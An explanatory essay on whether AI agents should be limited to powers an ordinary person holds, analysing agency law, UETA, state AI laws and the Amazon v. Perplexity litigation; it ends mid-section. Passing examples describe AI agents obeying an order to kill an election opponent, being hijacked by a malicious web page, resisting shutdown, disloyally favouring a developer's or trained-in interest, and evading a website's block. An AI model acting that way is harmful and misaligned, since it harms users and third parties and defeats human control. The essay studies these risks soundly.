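# Whether AI agents should hold only powers any human citizen could exercise

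## What the principle says and which person it measures by

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It may search the web, write to people, fill in forms, spend money or negotiate with other software on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Under one proposal, the ordinary-person limit, an AI agent acting for someone may do only what an ordinary person could lawfully do. The proposal has no single founder. Political philosophers, constitutional lawyers, legislators and software engineers have each supplied part of it, and their contributions are hard to reconcile, mainly because "an ordinary person" can refer to several different people.

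Suppose a developer asks a town council for permission to build a block of flats on a car park, and the council publishes the drawings and invites written comments. A resident whose kitchen faces the car park tells her agent to object. The agent reads the drawings and the council's planning policies, finds that the block would be two storeys higher than the policies recommend, and drafts a letter about height and lost daylight. She approves the letter, and the agent submits it in her name. The principle allows this because any adult in the town with a free weekend could have done the same. It would not allow the agent to use a council officer's login to refuse the application, because no resident may decide a planning application.

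### Permissions, powers and capabilities

A limit on agents could restrict their permissions, their legal powers or their capabilities. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished the first two in the early twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes his scheme as by far the most widely followed analysis of what rights consist of. A liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") is the absence of a duty. The resident has a liberty to walk down a public street because she owes nobody a duty to stay off it. A power is the ability to change legal relations by a deliberate act. When she signs a contract to have her roof mended, she creates a debt and a duty.

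A person can have a legal power without the liberty to use it, or the liberty without the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thief under the old "market overt" rule, which could make a buyer in an open market the true owner of stolen goods. The thief had the power to pass on ownership but was not at liberty to do so. Conversely, a man in a pub is at liberty to declare that he sentences his neighbour to five years in prison, but he lacks the power to sentence anyone, so his declaration has no legal effect.

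The planning objection involves both a liberty and a power. The resident has a liberty to write to the council. In England she also has a modest power, because sending her letter in time puts the council under a duty to consider it.

To work, the limit must cover both liberties and powers. An agent may do an act only if an ordinary person could do it without breaking the law and could give it any legal effect it is meant to have. A rule about liberties alone would not forbid what the man in the pub did, even if software did it in a country whose parliament had given the software's words legal effect.

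Capability is what a system can bring about, whether or not it is allowed to. The ordinary-person limit does not restrict it. An agent that reads nine hundred pages of planning documents in a minute does something no resident can do, but it breaks no version of the rule, since reading public documents is lawful at any speed. A stricter limit could also hold agents to human pace, but it would remove most of the reason for using them. The drawback of leaving capability out is that the rule relies on legal limits that lawmakers designed for people, who tire and sleep.

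The principle also sets only an upper limit on what an agent may do. The resident could lawfully telephone every councillor at home, but that does not mean her agent may, because she authorised only one letter.

### Every person, some person, or this user

Supporters often phrase the rule as "only powers any citizen could exercise". "Any" is ambiguous because it can mean all, as in "any child could do that", or at least one, as in "if any child did that". "Citizen" is also imprecise. A foreign national may object to flats planned next door just as a citizen may, so "private person" is closer to the intended meaning.

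Let L(p) stand for the set of acts that person p may lawfully do, counting an act only if p also has any legal power it requires. Let P be the set of private persons, and let u be the user, the one for whom the agent works. The limit then has three possible meanings:

- The every-person reading allows the acts that are open to everyone, the intersection of L(p) over all p in P.
- The some-person reading allows the acts that are open to at least one private person, the union of L(p) over all p in P.
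- The this-user reading allows the acts that are open to the user, L(u).

When the user is a private person, the intersection is a subset of L(u), and L(u) is a subset of the union. Four acts show how much these three sets differ.

| Act | Every person | Some person | This user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the council | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buying a newspaper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
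| Prescribing a drug | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed only if the user is a licensed prescriber |
| Sentencing an offender | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the user is a judge |

A pensioner who may buy a copy of a newspaper may also, competition and foreign-ownership rules aside, buy the company that prints it, even if she can't afford to. The limit is based on legal entitlement and doesn't count capabilities such as wealth. An agent that bought every local paper in a county for a rich principal would therefore pass on all three readings.

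The some-person reading restrains very little, because it combines every licence that anybody holds. Its "ordinary person" is at once a surgeon, an airline pilot, a barrister and a gas fitter, so a florist's agent could write prescriptions because a doctor may. It even permits some coercion. In *Criminals in Uniform*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2012) points out that in England private bailiffs enforcing court debts have special permission to seize goods, just as customs officers do. Every private bank account also has a holder who may lawfully withdraw the money, so this reading, taken literally, would let the resident's agent empty her neighbour's account.

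The every-person reading, by contrast, allows too little. Not everyone may open the resident's email, draw on her account or sell her car, so her agent could do none of these for her. Nor could it write to the council or make most contracts, because courts have barred some people from the first and small children cannot do the second. A sensible drafter would fix this by counting only adults under no special restriction, and by describing acts in terms of one's own affairs ("draw on one's own account"). That version is workable for household business, but it still rules out everything that needs a licence, which includes a great deal of useful work such as driving a van, dispensing a medicine or signing off an audit.

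The this-user reading needs no such repair for property, since the resident may draw on her own account but not on her neighbour's. Software engineers already build to this reading. A developer's blog post, *AI Agents Security*, recommends treating an agent as if it were the user, with the same privileges and the same view of the system. In its example, a shopping agent sees only that customer's orders and can add items to the cart, and its actions go through the same business rules and audit trail as everyone else's. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by the legal scholar O'Keefe and others, cites a similar approach in the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should look for, and defined it partly by the duties the law would impose on "similarly situated persons". That phrase refers to people in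 the same position, which is much more specific than "any citizen".

L(u) grows with the user's powers. It includes prescribing if the user is a doctor and sentencing if she is a judge, so it does not limit the agent to what an ordinary person may do. The version that best keeps both parts of the idea requires an act to be within L(u) and also of a kind that an ordinary adult may do in her own affairs. A judge's agent can then book the judge's train but cannot pass sentence. A bankrupt's agent may do less than most people's agents because its user may do less. People disagree about whether the second condition should be relaxed for licensed professions, and about how to treat non-delegable acts such as voting, which every adult citizen may do but must do personally.

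### When the principal is a company

Many agents will work for companies, which are awkward to compare with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts corporations among the holders of private powers, as opposed to the public powers that belong to the state and its officers. Some of these private powers, such as issuing shares in oneself or merging with another company, are unavailable to any human. (Companies also lack some human powers, such as marrying or making a will.) So L(company) does not fit even inside the union of everything humans may do, and the three readings no longer nest neatly.

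A drafter could handle corporate powers, such as issuing shares, in two ways. The first is to keep the human measure, so that the agent may prepare the documents for a share issue but the board decides on it. The second is to measure the agent against the company's staff. *Law-Following AI* observes that the law regulates corporations by regulating the humans through whom they act. Every corporate act therefore traces back to some human officer, and the agent could be allowed to do whatever a human in that post could do. This suits business much better, but it implicitly gives up the ordinary person as the measure, because a finance director who may move fifty million pounds has powers that ordinary people lack, just as a judge does.

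Which person the principle measures by can depend on a single word. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include partnerships, companies and other non-governmental organisations, and uses "human" in the one clause that makes a comparison with people. If a law used "person" for the ordinary-person limit, under a definition like that one, the limit would allow every power that corporations have.

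Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would say that comparing an AI agent with a citizen is the wrong starting point. They divide society into People, the State and Enterprises, and argue that some AI systems now form a fourth actor because of what they do, leaving aside whether they are conscious or deserve personhood. On their account, these systems screen job applicants, decide loans and steer information at a scale closer to that of institutions than individuals, and a legal approach that looks for separate wrongs against separate people will miss how they change decision-making as a whole. The objection has force, because L(p), on any reading, doesn't account for a single system writing half the letters a council receives. But their remedy, a set of checks and balances among the four actors, doesn't settle what one agent may do for one resident. The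 limit does, and a legislature could adopt both.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest piece of the principle comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, which argues that no legislature can have arbitrary power over its people's lives and property. Locke reasons that a legislature has only the joint power that the members of society gave up to it, and "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". Since nobody has arbitrary power over anyone's life, including his own, nobody could have given a legislature that power. Applied to an AI agent, this argument leads to the this-user reading, under which a resident who cannot decide planning applications cannot give her software the power to decide them. Elsewhere in the book, Locke describes the natural condition of mankind as one of equality, with "no one having more than another", which is closer to the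 idea behind the common ceiling.

Locke also saw a limit to the argument. He warns in the *Second Treatise* that a man is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 men than under that of 100,000 men acting separately. Even if each of the 100,000 has only an ordinary man's power, the danger comes from one man commanding them all, and a rule about what each may do does not address that.

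The second piece comes from A. V. Dicey, the English constitutional lawyer, who wrote that an English official who acts without legal justification, whether Prime Minister or constable, must answer for it just as a private citizen would. Officials can still have powers that other people lack. Gardner, who defends Dicey's doctrine, points out that police officers have extra permissions to enter land, seize goods and detain people, and that Dicey never denied this. Under the doctrine, an officer who relies on such a permission must plead it as a defence in an ordinary court, against an ordinary charge, as a gas company's meter reader would have to. For designers of agents, the doctrine supports equal answerability, so that nobody escapes a claim for trespass by pointing out that a machine did it, but it gives no reason to deny an agent special powers.

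The newest piece comes from state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the act, one kind of "catastrophic risk" is that such a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same wording. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*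 (2026).

The phrase is useful because crimes such as murder and theft depend on a state of mind, and whether software has one is contested. By imagining a human in the software's place, a court or regulator can classify the conduct without settling that question. But the phrase is a weak precedent for the ordinary-person limit. The comparison covers four crimes, at a catastrophic scale. It defines a risk that large developers must assess and report on, but it takes no power away from any agent. Both acts also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from the definition, so it would not cover an agent that lawfully exercised public power.

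O'Keefe and colleagues go much further in the same direction. They want the law to place duties on AI agents about as broad as those on human beings, and to require developers, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They contrast this "law-following AI" with "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to break the law for their principals whenever that is advantageous. Their proposal limits an agent's liberties, so a law-following agent in a tax office could still issue penalties if a statute authorised it to, whereas the ordinary-person limit would not let it issue any.

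### The case for the limit

The principle's first merit is that it lets people predict what an agent may do. The planning officer who opens the resident's letter may have no idea whether the resident or her software wrote it, and doesn't need to know, because it has the standing of a resident's letter either way. Everybody who deals with other people's agents is in the officer's position. They already have a sense of what a neighbour, a customer or a stranger on the telephone may demand of them, and under the principle they can apply it to agents too. If machines had a special code of powers, the people who had to learn it would be those with the least reason to study it. The principle makes the kind of act predictable but not the quantity, so the officer could reasonably be surprised to receive four thousand letters.

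Existing law also fits this sort of agent better than any other. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and the investors' pitch to a team of agents. One agent may breach a website's terms while collecting data, and another may overstate the company's prospects so badly that a human in its place would have committed fraud. They may also need to buy data under a contract, sign a confidentiality agreement, or go to court when a supplier fails to deliver. Kolt distinguishes three relations between agents and law: they are subject to it in practice, they use it, and in time they will help to write and enforce it. Nearly all of the start-up's business involves the first two, where the rules for people supply at least a starting answer. The limit would allow those two and keep agents out of making and enforcing law.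 A legislature would not first have to decide whether software is a person, because the agent would have no powers of its own and would use its principal's.

The weightiest argument for the ordinary-person limit is about force. *Law-Following AI* imagines an American president in 2032 who is losing an election and orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. An AI adviser with authority to pass commands down the chain relays the order, and the agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe and colleagues tell the story to show why such agents should refuse. The ordinary-person limit would act earlier, by keeping the adviser and the team out of their posts, because no private citizen may transmit a military order or conduct offensive operations for the state. The president would then have had to find human officers willing to carry out the killing.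 Unlike refusal, withholding the power doesn't depend on the agent's training having worked, but it only helps if someone also withholds the access, since hacking a bus takes no legal power.

Even so, the limit would still allow machines some coercion, because ordinary people may use a little. In English law anyone may use force in self-defence, and in some circumstances anyone may make an arrest. Gardner thinks people have these permissions simply as people. Malcolm Thorburn, the legal theorist Gardner was arguing with, thinks that a private person who makes an arrest is standing in for the police and holds a public office while doing so. If Thorburn is right, a rule that bars agents from public power already bars a security robot from detaining a shoplifter. If Gardner is right, the robot is arguably doing only what any shopper could, and whoever drafts the rule will have to exclude the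 use of force explicitly.

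## What the law of agency already provides

The law of agency is the body of rules that common-law courts developed over centuries to govern how far one person can act through another, for example to buy, sign or speak. A drafter of the ordinary-person limit could take a good deal from it, because it already settles, for human agents, whose powers an agent uses and what happens when agents exceed their authority. The usual American reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow although it does not bind them.

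### How one person comes to act for another

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency begins when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. A neighbour who sells the principal's car without being asked is not her agent. The principal keeps that control throughout the relationship. She can change her instructions, and under section 3.10 she can end the agent's authority even if she has promised not to.

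An agent's actual authority determines what he may do. Section 2.01 gives him authority for an act if, at the time, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to do it. Some of this authority is express, because she spelled it out. The rest is implied, since nobody can spell out everything, and section 2.02 extends it to acts "necessary or incidental" to what she is trying to achieve. Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school texts, uses the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes. He does not need separate permission to pick up the half-inch socket, but the request would not authorize him to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

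Most disputes about an agent's authority fall between the clear cases. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who hands her assistant a document at three in the afternoon, tells him it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and gets on the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. They think he probably had authority to choose the more expensive option because the task was urgent and she had given no directions about how to send it. They also cite an American court's ruling that authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. At the other extreme, they mention a hypothetical AI agent from an OpenAI paper that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and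 buys a plane ticket to Japan.

AI agents will often work from instructions much vaguer than the employer's. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which site to use, what to sell or how to find customers, so nearly all the agent's authority has to be implied. The common law sometimes requires a human agent in that position to ask the principal for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask too.

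Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. Suppose a shop owner introduces her manager to a supplier as the person who does the buying, but privately tells him never to order more than $5,000 of stock. He orders $8,000. He had no actual authority to order that much, but the supplier reasonably believed he did, and under section 2.03 the owner must pay because that belief is "traceable to" her introduction. The manager could not have created apparent authority just by telling the supplier that he was in charge. His apparent authority can also outlast his dismissal, since under section 3.11 it continues until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe in it.

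In Hohfeld's terms, the manager had a power that he was not at liberty to use. Section 8.09 obliges him to stay within his actual authority, so the owner can claim against him, but the supplier keeps the contract. The owner could lawfully have ordered $8,000 of stock herself, so a rule that an agent may do only what its principal could do would not have stopped the manager from exceeding her instructions. Agency law therefore limits an agent both to what the principal can do and, much more tightly, to what she has asked for. The ordinary-person limit replaces only the first of these limits.

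An agent generally may not pass his work on to someone else. Section 3.15 allows him to appoint a subagent only if he has authority to do so, and he then answers to the principal for what the subagent does. According to Kolt, this authority usually comes from the principal's consent, or from an emergency in which the agent cannot reach her and has to protect her interests. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create further agents to help with a task. Kolt asks whether such an agent should also be free to hire people, as researchers had the language model GPT-4 do to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Agency law's starting point is that the user must have agreed to this, though it is harder to say whether clicking through a page of settings counts as real agreement.

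### The principal's powers as the ceiling

Section 3.04(1) is the rule closest to the ordinary-person limit. It lets an individual act through an agent only if she would have the capacity to do the act herself when the agent does it. Someone who cannot make a binding contract because a court has put her affairs under a guardian cannot get around the order by having her nephew sign for her. The rule applies Locke's point about legislatures to private business, and it amounts to the this-user reading of the limit.

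The agent's own capacity matters much less. Under section 3.05 almost any person can act for another, so a fifteen-year-old girl can buy timber on her father's account and bind him to pay, although she could probably cancel the same contract made for herself. The rule is therefore easy to apply to software, since nobody has to work out what powers a program has.

Agency law does not, however, limit agents to the powers of an ordinary person. Section 3.04(2) leaves an organisation's capacity to the law that governs that organisation, so a company's agent is limited by what the company can do rather than what a human could do. A common limit for all agents, rather than a separate one for each principal, would have to come from outside agency law.

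The rule that an agent can do no more than its principal could do in person has an exception. An agent's authority normally ends if the principal loses her mental capacity, but section 3.08(2) lets her sign a document in advance that keeps it in force. If a woman signs one at seventy and develops dementia at eighty, her agent can sell her house even though she no longer can. The law allows this because she chose the arrangement while she was able to. An ordinary-person limit that compared an AI agent with its user at the moment of each act would forbid such arrangements, and the agent would have to stop acting just when a user with dementia most needed help. It would be better to compare the agent with what the user could do when she gave the authority.

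A person must do some acts herself, even if she has full capacity. Under section 3.04(3), if the law does not allow her to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it does not count as hers. Examples of such acts include making a sworn statement and voting in an American public election. Many shareholders, by contrast, vote by proxy, which section 3.12(2) recognises.

If AI agents were allowed to do whatever any citizen could do, only the ban on delegating a public vote would stop an agent from voting for its user. A legislature can relax that ban, and some have. Britain lets a voter who cannot get to the polling station appoint another person as proxy. It also limits how many voters one proxy may represent, which would prevent a single program from voting for many people.

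Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would go much further, giving every citizen an AI agent trained on that citizen's political views, moral intuitions and spending preferences. Each agent would read every bill before parliament and vote on it as its owner would wish. The owner could decide how much freedom to give the agent and could vote on particular questions herself. Lavi argues that direct democracy fails in large societies because no one has time to read all the legislation, and that software could read all of it.

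She raises several objections herself. Voters who bear no responsibility for the results may be capricious, and anyone who can manipulate what the agents read can manipulate the vote, so she wants constitutional safeguards for basic principles. Her most pressing worry is that the people with the power to set up the system would have to give that power away. She replies with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that a model nobody develops will certainly never be used.

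Her answer on privacy is weaker. She suggests that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and that the need for it may disappear once power is widely spread. But secret ballots also protect people from employers, husbands and vote-buyers, none of whom would go away. If an agent held a detailed record of how its owner votes, any of them could demand to see it.

Her plan needs two changes in the law, since citizens do not currently vote on most bills and could not delegate the vote to software if they did. The ordinary-person limit bars agents from voting only as long as election law does. Once a legislature had made both changes, any citizen could vote on bills through a program, and the limit would no longer rule out her plan.

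Agency law also sets no general cap on how many agents a person may appoint or how much they may do for her. With human agents, the main limit was their wages. The law itself relies on holding the principal liable for what follows. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* builds on the idea that people who act through others should not thereby escape the consequences. As Kolt notes, Dalley also observes that an enterprise grows when it uses agents, and that its extra activity brings extra risk to the public. But liability works through lawsuits over particular harms, so nobody could sue over four thousand lawful letters to a planning officer.

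### What agents owe and what principals pay for

Under section 8.01, a human agent has a duty to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job. He may not take a secret commission from the hotel he books, act for the other side, compete with his principal or use her confidential information for himself. She can consent to any of these, but only if he deals with her in good faith and tells her the facts that matter. He must also act with the care that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and special skills raise that standard. Kolt points out that if this last rule applied to AI, a well-funded developer might avoid building a specialist medical or legal agent, because a specialist would face a higher standard, and leave the field to companies with less money to spend on safety.

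Outsiders mostly care about who pays. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of the job. A principal is also liable for wrongs she authorised or later adopted, and for harm caused by her own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. The agent is liable too, which gives a human agent a reason to refuse to do wrong. Kolt thinks the rule about careless selection and supervision would suit companies that design and deploy AI agents. Rules that base liability on control suit them less well. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could reduce their liability under such rules by controlling their software less.

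### Why a program is not an agent in law

However, an "AI agent" that books a flight is not an agent under American law. Section 1.04 of the Restatement allows only persons to be agents, and it defines persons as individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. A comment to the section adds that computer programs are, "at present", instruments of the people who use them. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and partnership, takes the same view even of a program that acts as an intermediary.

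The definition isn't the only obstacle to treating a program as a legal agent. Agency requires both parties to consent, and a program doesn't consent to anything when a user switches it on. It also has no money to pay compensation, so a user couldn't recover any from it for breach of a duty of loyalty.

Some scholars disagree. Kolt lists several, among them John Fischer, who argued in the 1990s that if a business uses a computer in the way it uses a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Others reply that agency law would only complicate matters, and Simon Chesterman gives the strongest reason. A principal is not usually liable for acts beyond her agent's actual or apparent authority, so treating software as an agent would give its user an excuse when the software did something she did not expect. The words "at present" allow courts to change their position, but an outsider who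 has suffered a loss has little reason to want them to.

American legislatures dealt with the practical problem of contracts made by software a quarter of a century ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that the agents' action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

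Despite the name, neither statute makes the program an agent in the older sense. Under the official comments to UETA, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows what a company may argue if the law leaves the question open. A man who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after booking, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal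 entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It answered that the chatbot is "still just a part of" the airline's website, a passage highlighted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal academics. The tribunal awarded the passenger $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*.

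The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because a company is liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The tribunal did not have to decide what a chatbot is. According to the law firm Lerners, it found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care, carelessly gave him misleading information through the chatbot, and caused him a loss when he relied on it. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a company's chatbot giving information, which is a different problem from an AI agent making contracts for a customer.

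### A holiday over budget

Suppose a teacher in Ohio tells her assistant to book flights and a hotel for a week in Lisbon for two, for no more than $3,000 in total. He books a hotel with a river view and no right to cancel, and the total comes to $4,200.

If the assistant is human, he had no actual authority for the booking. She had named a figure, so he could not reasonably have believed that she wanted him to exceed it. Whether she must pay the hotel depends on what the hotel knew:

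- If she had written to the hotel to say that her assistant would arrange everything, he had apparent authority and she must pay.
- If the hotel had only his word that he was acting for her, she need not pay, and the hotel has to pursue him.
- If he booked in his own name and never mentioned her, section 2.06(2) prevents her from relying on a private spending limit that the hotel had no reason to suspect.
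- If she learns the price and goes to Lisbon anyway, she has probably ratified the booking. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition of ratification: affirming an earlier act, which then counts as if she had authorised it.

If she has to pay and has not accepted the overspending, she can claim the extra $1,200 from the assistant, because he broke his duty to stay within his authority.

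If an AI agent with her card details and login takes his place, the hotel's website receives a booking in her name, from her account, with a valid card. Under UETA and E-SIGN it makes no difference that no human looked at the terms, and the program's act is very likely to count as her own. Her $3,000 limit was an instruction to her own tool, and the hotel never saw it. She owes the hotel $4,200 unless it chooses to waive some or all of it.

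Her defences are weak. UETA's rule on mistakes protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program, for example by typing 11 instead of 1, but it doesn't obviously help someone whose own program makes the error. The general law of mistake would help her mainly if the hotel had reason to know that something was wrong, as it would if the agent had booked forty rooms for two people. She might have a stronger defence if a malicious web page had hijacked the agent, because E-SIGN covers only acts attributable to her, and a court could decide that the hijacked agent's were not.

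So the law can bind a user more tightly by what software does than by what a human assistant does, and she can't sue the software. She could try to sue the company that supplied the agent, but Desai and Riedl expect such companies to offer agents under terms of service that disclaim perfect operation, as software companies do now.

Every version of the ordinary-person limit would have allowed this booking. The teacher needed a way to make the agent follow her instructions, and scholars disagree about how much agency law can help with that.

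### An analogy or a specification

Kolt, Desai and Riedl agree that courts should not simply apply agency law to software, but they all use it to identify problems. Kolt finds it very useful for this. AI agents know things their users don't, act on vague authority, may serve someone other than the user and may pass work on to other agents, all of which are old complaints about human agents. According to the Restatement, a principal's control is never complete, because no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

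Kolt expects the usual remedies to run into trouble with AI agents. A commission motivates a salesman because he wants money, and a program doesn't. A developer could perhaps build one that did, but it would then have its own interests that could conflict with its user's, which is the problem the commission was supposed to solve. Many failures also come from incompetence. A bonus wouldn't help a customer-service agent that misstates a refund policy because the question is unfamiliar.

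People hire agents because they lack the time or skill to do the work themselves, so supervision has always been incomplete. It gets harder when an AI agent takes thousands of steps at a speed nobody can follow. Developers can use other AI agents as monitors, but these may have the same faults. Punishment is also hard, because fines and disgrace do not deter software, and switching an agent off may be very expensive if a business depends on it, or difficult if the agent can resist. Kolt would therefore rely on identifying and logging what agents do, and on holding liable whoever was best able to prevent the harm and can afford to pay for it.

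Desai and Riedl, a lawyer and a computer scientist, think this list of failures rests on a mistaken expectation that remedies designed for people will work on programs. They treat agency law as a specification, a statement of what a system must achieve and avoid, and ask how software can meet it. On some points they think software can do better than the law. A human agent has a duty to tell his principal what she needs to know, but he can easily disobey. A developer can build a program to report automatically. Agency law relies on fear of liability to make an agent disclose whom he acts for, whereas a website can require proof of identity before it accepts an order. A website can also block the agent, as Amazon is trying to do in court with Perplexity's shopping agent.

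Under their approach, the payment system would enforce the teacher's $3,000 limit. She could give the agent a card that declines any payment taking the total above $3,000. The hotel would then refuse the booking, and questions about actual or apparent authority would hardly arise.

This works well for limits that a machine can count, but less well for implied authority, because no payment system can tell whether $150 was a reasonable price for an urgent courier. Desai and Riedl accept that nobody can precisely specify the task of an agent that operates in the open world, so the agent has to keep some judgement, and Kolt's doubts about supervision fully apply to that judgement. Their claim that software has little room to disobey also depends on how the control is enforced. A bank can enforce a card limit whatever the agent does, but the agent might get around a restriction on which services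 it knows about. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that an agent with direct access to the user's computer, such as OpenClaw, can run any command that a person could.

Desai and Riedl also disagree with Kolt about loyalty. They describe a user who asks an agent for a record player for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, though another shop sells the same model for $300, because the more expensive shop has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favoured that cause. In a worse version, the agent's developer has a deal with the shop and may take a commission. The user got what she asked for within her budget, but the agent was still disloyal. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl want to add loyalty to the list. They note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the deploying company's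 instructions above the user's, so an agent could be following secret orders that conflicted with hers.

Kolt worries about the opposite fault, that an agent that serves only its user may set unfair prices for her customers or buy goods whose production badly damages the environment. Kolt therefore wants agents to serve a wider range of interests. Desai and Riedl answer that an agent told to weigh everybody's interests, without being given a ranking, has no way to decide between them.

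For an agent that works with its user's money and legal powers, loyalty to the user is the better starting point. The law already protects other people from some of what she might want, and a law-following agent would refuse to break it for her. When the agent bought from the animal-welfare shop, though, it spent $50 of her money on a cause she hadn't chosen. Agency law handles this simply, by having the agent disclose the conflict and let the principal decide. If the agent had shown her both record players and explained its preference, she could have made an informed choice about whether to spend the extra $50.

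## Whether a user's permission lets an agent into another company's website

The shops in Desai and Riedl's record-player example were willing to sell to an agent, but other shops are not, and a user's instructions may not be enough to let her agent into their websites. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI start-up, claims that a shopping agent has whatever rights its user has, which is roughly the this-user reading of the ordinary-person limit. Perplexity has won so far, but on a much narrower argument.

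### A shopping assistant and two court orders

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user who is logged in to her Amazon account can ask it to find and buy a kettle. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next.

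The dispute began before Comet. In a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), says that Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it ran itself. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms. The following August, Amazon found Comet's agent operating in customers' own accounts, with the browser identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and Kaba says that Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

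Perplexity replied to the letter in a public post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), telling users that the Assistant visits a website with "your credentials, your permissions, and your rights". Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

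On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, after indicating that it was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' password-protected accounts until the case was over. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon put up $1 billion in case the order proved to be wrong. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, suspended the order within days and lifted it on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

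### Who entered Amazon's computers

The part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what one is authorised to reach. A business can sue if the violation costs it at least $5,000 within a year. A court must decide who accessed the computer and whether that person was authorised to do so. Amazon's case was much stronger on authorisation than on access, because it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stay out.

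It also had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page, and it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the CFAA because the members' consent could not override Facebook's refusal. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission. Judge Chesney applied the same reasoning to Comet, which she found was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

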